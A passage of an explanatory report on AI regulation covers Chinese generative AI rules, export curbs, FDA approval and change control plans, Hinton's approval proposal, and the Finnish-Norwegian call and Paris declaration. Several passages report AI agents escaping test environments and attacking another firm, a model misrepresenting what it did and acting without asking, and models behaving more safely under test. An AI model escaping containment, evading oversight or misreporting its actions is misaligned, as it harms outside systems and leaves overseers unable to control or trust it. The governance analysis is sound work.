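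Some of the other changes may matter less than they appear to. The draft took its real-name requirement from the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. Providers can still face penalties under that law and the laws on data and personal information. Where those laws have no applicable provision, officials can suspend the service. The draft's Chinese wording on research is ambiguous and may cover only development that leads to a public service. If so, the final text mainly made that limit explicit.

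The agencies also added a requirement that providers report illegal content to the authorities, and a power for the CAC to ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

The CAC returned to the question of addiction in its December 2025 draft on human-like services, which was aimed at chatbots that offer emotional companionship, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. A regulator that issues a series of narrow rules can drop a duty that is hard to define and take it up again later for the products where it matters most.

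### Filing and security assessment

The main controls on a generative AI service work as follows.

1. The provider considers whether its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization".
2. If so, it carries out a security assessment under existing rules for internet services.
3. It files information about its algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and updates the filing when the algorithm changes.
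4. If inspectors ask, it explains where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) explains the two terms in the first step. Services with public opinion properties can influence what people think, as forums and blogs do. Services with a capacity for social mobilisation could encourage or organise collective action. A popular chatbot that answers questions about the news could easily fit the first description, so limiting the assessment to such services may exempt few important chatbots.

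The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that providers of human-like services must send a safety assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold based on users does not go out of date as training methods improve. It suits harms that grow with the audience, such as emotional dependence, but is little help with a hacking tool that a few skilled people use.

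### Why the agencies could act so fast

The agencies based the generative AI measures on powers in existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, so they did not need a new statute. The CAC approved the text at one of its office meetings, according to Air University, a US Air Force institution. Six other national bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, also signed it, so agreement was still necessary, but only within the executive. The measures went from draft to application in about the same time that EU legislators have to object to a delegated act.

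Much of the text also repeated earlier rules. The filing requirement came from the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the duty to label images and video came from the rules on synthetic media. Officials already had forms and procedures for both, and companies could start complying within weeks.

Calling the measures "interim" made it easier to publish an imperfect text, because everyone could expect a revision. The label also makes the rules politically easier to change. But the measures contain no sunset or review clause, so they don't require anyone to revise them, and they still apply more than three years later.

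The Ministry of Commerce has since acted even faster than the CAC. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and opened a month-long consultation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, including those already under way. No earlier revision of the export list had required this. In ChinaTalk's view, the government wants better data before it decides what to license. If so, the ministry can collect that data while it acts, but companies had to start registering before they could comment on the requirement.

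### What the speed costs

A company affected by a Chinese rule has few ways to contest it. Chinese courts can decline to rely on an agency's rule in a particular case but cannot annul it, and no elected opposition can delay it. Consultation has some effect. Industry figures and legal experts publicly criticised the 2023 draft, and the final text met several of their likely objections, but the agencies decided for themselves which criticisms to accept. The comment period can also be very short. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026), a notice in Japanese, reports that the National Data Administration took comments on its draft policy on data for AI from 26 November to 6 December 2026.

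Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prevent "fake and harmful information", and officials have wide discretion to decide what these phrases cover. This flexibility helps a rule stay current, since a regulator can apply it to a product that nobody foresaw, but it also lets the regulator punish criticism of the government. Chen's article shows how closely the two aims are connected. He warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but also about political rumours, which he called a threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security".

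One product can also be subject to several sets of rules. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a compulsory ethics standard that would bar humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). A talking companion robot could then fall under that standard, the rules on human-like interaction, the generative AI measures and the labelling rules, with different agencies responsible for different parts. Small companies may struggle to keep track of these duties without the specialists that large companies can pay for.

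Governments that want stronger checks than China's can still achieve some of this speed. A parliament can delegate narrow powers, reuse an existing register and let a rule start provisionally, while courts keep the right to strike it down. This would be slower than the Chinese procedure mainly when somebody objects. The Chinese procedure is also fast because nobody outside the executive can block a rule, and a democracy could not copy that without giving up some of its own checks.

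### Dangerous capabilities

The generative AI measures require evaluations before deployment, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they apply to public services and not to internal research. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore overstates their reach when it argues that they establish government oversight of frontier AI development. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into another firm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the measures would not have required any safeguards on that test. Ordinary law against hacking could apply, but only after the break-in.

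The measures also don't require providers to test whether their models can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. A chatbot that gave such help would probably violate the ban on content that endangers national security. But a model can avoid every forbidden political topic and still be capable of hacking.

Models with published weights present another difficulty. The measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface. They do not mention publishing a model for others to download, which many leading Chinese developers do. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing official concern about the abuse of such models and about loss of control.

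That concern appears mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2024, a safety framework prepared under the CAC's guidance said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines for agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a risk and ask developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The danger extends to Chinese models as well as American ones. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

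Officials have begun to turn these concerns into firmer requirements. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China is drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI said would be the first in the world. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. A state-led safety benchmark for large models is also being developed, but the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and false answers.

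The export proposal comes closer to a threshold for frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it would restrict the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. The parameter threshold could soon cover many more models than it does now, because Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. The models covered by the ranking would change as the industry does. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but limiting exports does not make a model safer for users in China. The proposal also does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain.

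### Is a comprehensive law still coming?

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Later plans were vaguer, referring to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and *AI Governance in Higher Education* reports that many readers took this as a pause. It cites the scholar Ding, who argued in 2024 that China should keep adapting its rules to each context.

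Official statements in 2026 are more favourable to a comprehensive AI law but still give no date for one. In its March report, the national legislature's Standing Committee promised only further research (Cao and Jiang, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). The State Council promised in its plan of 11 May to speed up comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 bills it listed for submission was an AI law (*China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, translation in National Law Review, 2026). Legislators have meanwhile added some AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, and the revised version took effect on 1 January (*China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, Global Times, 2026).

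On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law and improve the rules for data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The narrow rules would therefore probably continue under a general law. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026) reports that officials would regularly assess how the new rules work and revise outdated clauses, and that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and weaknesses.

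A statute could impose duties on research laboratories, which the generative AI measures exempt, and set clearer limits on the CAC. But the statute and any amendments would have to pass the Standing Committee, which normally considers a bill three times. If legislators wrote a threshold or a test into the statute, China would lose much of its current speed in updating rules in the area where capabilities change fastest. Leaving those details to the agencies would keep that speed, but also most of the discretion that officials have now.

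## Testing and approval before release

Most AI rules let a company release a model unless something forbids it, so the public bears the risk while regulators decide. Pre-market approval reverses this by requiring a company to show that a product is acceptably safe before selling or releasing it. If the regulator is slow, the release is delayed, which hurts the company and the customers who could have benefited.

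### Thalidomide and American drug law

The United States already had a form of drug approval when thalidomide appeared. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and in response Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. The act required manufacturers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could normally start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

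A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. She had not approved it when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961.

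Thalidomide still caused birth defects in at least 17 American babies, because Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors. The law treated this distribution as testing, which needed no permission.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made three important changes.

- A manufacturer has to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.
- The FDA has to approve the drug before anyone can sell it, so silence no longer counts as consent.
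- The manufacturer has to send the FDA its plans before it starts testing the drug on people.

The effectiveness requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of the drug industry's prices and claims, which began in 1959. It had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but the thalidomide disaster gave Kefauver's stalled bill the support it needed.

The burden of proof is on the manufacturer. It can't sell the drug without the evidence, even if nobody has shown that the drug does harm. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so praise from doctors who have tried the drug is not enough. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or a placebo and compare the results. The FDA has usually wanted two such trials, though it can accept one with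 other confirming evidence.

No drug is harmless, so the FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market, but the FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a cancer of the bone marrow. These uses involved different patients and benefits, and the FDA required strict controls to keep the drug away from pregnant women.

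Approval also has drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs each year after the 1962 amendments as before, and he argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other researchers replied that the decline had started before the amendments.

### What Hinton proposes

Hinton argued for a similar system on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he said a drug company has to do "about a billion dollars worth of work" to convince the FDA, and that this was the least society should ask of AI companies. Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators he had just attended. He did not want AI development to stop, and said regulation should work like a steering wheel as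 well as a brake.

His two accounts of the proposal set different standards. In October he talked about convincing a regulator that a system is safe. In the November Guardian interview, he wanted statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. A chatbot that occasionally gives bad medical advice might fall short of the first standard but easily meet the second.

Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* asks what a model would need to be approved for release, but Hinton's reported remarks leave most of that question unanswered.

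| Question | US drug law | Hinton's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which products need approval? | New drugs | AI models, with no stated lower limit |
| For which uses? | Those the manufacturer lists on the label | Not specified |
| What evidence counts? | Controlled trials | "Very good statistical evidence" |
| When does a company first need permission? | Before trials on people | Before release |
| What if the product changes? | Important changes need further approval | Not specified |

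The comparison with thalidomide supports him better than he suggests. He uses it to warn against relying on lawsuits, and Clubic notes that affected families had to go to court after the harm was done. But at the time the United States had an approval rule that kept the drug off the American market.

The billion dollars that Hinton said drug companies spend is a less helpful comparison, and he did not propose it as a figure for AI. Heim and Koessler's low estimate for the computing in a training run of 10^26 operations was about $70 million, so a billion-dollar approval process would cost about 14 times as much. OpenAI could probably pay that, but a small developer could not, and LeCun's worry that safety rules protect large companies would fully apply.

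### Approving changes in advance

A drug's formula usually stays the same after approval, but AI developers often update their models. The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that use AI, such as software that analyzes scans. If every update needed a new application, hospitals might keep using a worse version for months while the agency reviewed a better one.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer applying to sell a medical device describes future changes to it. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on what a plan for AI software should contain.

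A hypothetical device examines CT scans of the head for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. On a test set of 1,000 scans, 300 of which show bleeding, the version the FDA authorised finds 276 of the 300 and wrongly flags 84 of the other 700.

1. **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. Here it wants to retrain the software on new scans to reduce false alarms, and to make it work with scanners from two more manufacturers, which it names.
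2. **Method for making and testing them.** The plan says where the new scans will come from, how engineers will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how hospitals will learn about the update. A new version must find at least 276 of the 300 bleeds and flag no more than 84 healthy scans. Engineers may not use the test scans in training, because that would inflate the scores.
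3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the tests deal with the risks. For example, training on scans from new machines could make the software worse on the old ones, so the manufacturer will report results for each type of scanner separately.

Suppose the engineers produce two new versions. Version A finds 279 bleeds and wrongly flags 70 healthy scans, so the manufacturer can release it under the plan. Version B cuts false alarms in half, to 42, but finds only 267 bleeds. Radiologists might prefer it, but it does not meet the plan's criteria, and the manufacturer cannot decide afterwards to accept the trade-off. A real plan would also need a statistical margin, since three extra bleeds in 300 could be luck.

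| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Retraining, and the new version passes | Release it under the plan |
| Adding one of the two named scanner makers, and it passes | Release it under the plan |
| Detecting skull fractures as well | Apply again, because this is a new use |
| Telling doctors that a scan is clear and nobody needs to read it | Apply again, because the software would now replace a doctor's judgement |
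| Lowering the pass mark from 276 to 265 | Apply again, because this changes the plan itself |
| Changing the colour of a button | Normally just keep a record |

The last row shows that a change outside the plan doesn't always need a new application. The usual device rules still apply, and they require one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use in a major way.

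The plan removes most of the decision time for the changes it covers, because the FDA has decided on them in advance. The manufacturer also has to commit to its standards before it has a new version to sell. A company's if-then policy is meant to do the same, but the company can rewrite it on its own, while a manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement to weaken its plan.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

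The CT software does one job, so it is clear what counts as a mistake, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use for an authority to test. As thalidomide shows, a product can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another, so an authority could approve a model with restrictions. When OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, it did roughly what the FDA does with thalidomide, though no authority required it to.

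Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Approval before release would therefore be the authority's last chance to prevent harm. This makes an approval rule most useful for these models, but it would also put their publishers at the greatest disadvantage if the authority demanded near certainty that a model was safe.

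Hinton's standard of more good than harm also needs some way to add up very different effects. Suppose a model gives 20 million users a benefit worth $50 each, or $1 billion a year, and might contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The harm outweighs the benefit if the chance of catastrophe is above

$1 billion / $1 trillion = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year.

A clean record can't easily show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is low. If something has not happened in n independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. Showing that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe. Running many copies of the model at once doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same weaknesses and a single failure could affect them all.

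Drug trials have the same difficulty with rare side effects, but the FDA can withdraw a drug after a rare side effect harms a few patients. Hinton himself has said that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of such a new technology, which is hard to reconcile with asking companies for statistical proof. The authority would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as whether the model can plan a serious attack and whether skilled testers can get past its safeguards.

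Statistics are more useful for common misbehaviour. Entrepreneur reports that the model OpenAI shelved in September was more likely than earlier ones to misrepresent what it had done, and that it sometimes acted without asking the user. Testers can count such failures and compare the rate with a limit. A change control plan could include such a limit, so that a version that exceeded it could not go on sale under the plan.

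But a plan could cover only part of what changes between versions. A developer can say in advance that it will improve a model's French or make it refuse more dangerous requests, but it can't list abilities it doesn't expect. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's models suggests that important abilities can appear without much warning. One solution would be to let the plan cover routine updates only while the model stays below set levels of ability in fields such as hacking and biology. The developer would need to submit a new application if a version reached one of those levels, or if it could not rule out that the version had.

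The authority would still need tests that work, and AI tests can become useless within months. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps a little, because if a test becomes useless for its model, the company must find better evidence of safety before it can sell the model. The company would prefer tests that its model is likely to pass, so the authority would need enough expertise to reject weak ones. According to Huxiu, Hinton also warned that a model may behave more safely in tests than in use. He thinks AI could help to test other AI, but that people should still make the final decision.

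The FDA's target for reviewing a new type of drug is about a year from the application. If an AI authority took as long and time horizons doubled every four months, the best models could do tasks eight times as long by the time it reached a decision. Companies would probably keep using those newer models internally, so a slow authority would widen the gap between what the public can see and what developers already have. It could also make internal use a larger share of the total danger.

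### Permission before training or internal use

The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and a check at release would have come too late to stop it. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so under Hinton's proposal the company would not have had to apply for approval. Hinton recognises this problem. Asked whether a model could escape if the company had decided not to release it, he said, according to Huxiu, that a file of weights does nothing by itself and that the real risk begins when the company runs the model to test it.

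Supporters of approval can reply that the law could require permission earlier, as drug law has done since 1962. A drug company has to send the FDA its evidence and its plan before it first tests a new drug on people. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA stops it, but it needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell the drug. Early trials usually involve fewer than 100 people, and the company moves on to larger groups only if the results are good enough.

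An AI authority could divide development into similar stages.

| Permission needed before | What the authority could examine | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned computing, security and monitoring | What the model will be able to do |
| Internal tests with tools | The test environment and early results | How the model behaves with more freedom |
| Wide internal use | Results of contained tests | The effects of many agents working for weeks |
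| Release | All earlier results and the safeguards against misuse | What millions of users will try |

Before training, officials could judge only the developer's precautions, because no model would exist yet. At the second stage, the one that mattered in July, OpenAI would have had to explain how it had isolated the test and who would watch the agents. Officials could have insisted on monitoring software, which would have given a warning before the breach. But they might have missed the weak points in the isolation, since OpenAI's own security staff had let the tests resume a week earlier.

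Developers run far more tests than drug companies run trials, so no authority could approve each one individually. A regulator could instead approve a set of conditions for testing, much as the FDA approves a change control plan. For instance, tests without any connection to outside networks could go ahead freely, while a hacking test with reduced safeguards would need permission. Requiring approval for each test could delay the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous.

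A permission rule would also be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. A drug trial needs doctors and patients, some of whom may report violations, but a developer can test a model on its own computers with a few employees. Cloud providers' records could reveal a large training run but not what the developer did with the model afterwards. The rule would therefore need inspectors or protected whistleblowers. The research exemption in the EU AI Act suggests that legislators have so far been reluctant to regulate the stage before release.

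### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris declaration

Two international statements in the autumn of 2026 asked for more testing of frontier models. Neither asks for a system of approval like Hinton's.

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led the first. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, makes three requests:

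- that companies develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks
- that governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation
- that members of the United Nations explore a new institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

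Mandatory testing is weaker than approval, because a company could test a model, get a worrying result and release it anyway unless someone had the power to block the release. The call asks companies for mandatory testing, so it isn't clear who would make it mandatory. It also mentions only tests before deployment, although its introduction refers to AI systems that got around safeguards during testing.

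Leaders or ministers of 20 countries initially signed the call for control of frontier AI models, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, along with the president of the European Commission. By November, Clubic counted 33 signatory countries, including Finland. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of September. The call is much weaker without the United States and China, which build most frontier models.

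France organised the second statement, which governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that about fifty people took part, including the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. According to BetaKit, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The published lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open to new signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments but adds the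 Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero.

| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes promises | Nobody, since it only makes requests | Governments, researchers and developers |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluators should have sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
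| Training and internal use | Not mentioned | Developers must be able to shut down models they control |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories will build early warning systems and explore a cooperation mechanism |
| Permission before release | Not required | Not required |
| Legally binding | No | No |

The Paris declaration goes further in one respect relevant to the July attack, as it explicitly promises shutdown mechanisms during training and internal use. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the attack.

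Signatories also promise a common framework with tests that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", and a public collection of non-sensitive evaluation results. If they do this, a future approval authority would have some of the tools it needs. The declaration sets no deadline and names no body responsible for replacing tests that stop being useful.

Its strongest sentence commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, at every stage of a model's life. How much this adds depends on the country. Companies in the EU already have to follow the AI Act, while in countries without such standards they have nothing to comply with.

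Global News describes the declaration as non-binding and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa. He had no objection to its content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA also thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause supports their doubts.

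Trump's opposition is the main obstacle to a binding agreement. Clubic reports that he rejects any global system for governing AI and fears that rules would slow the United States in its race with China. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on global rules. That agreement would need support from both the United States and China.
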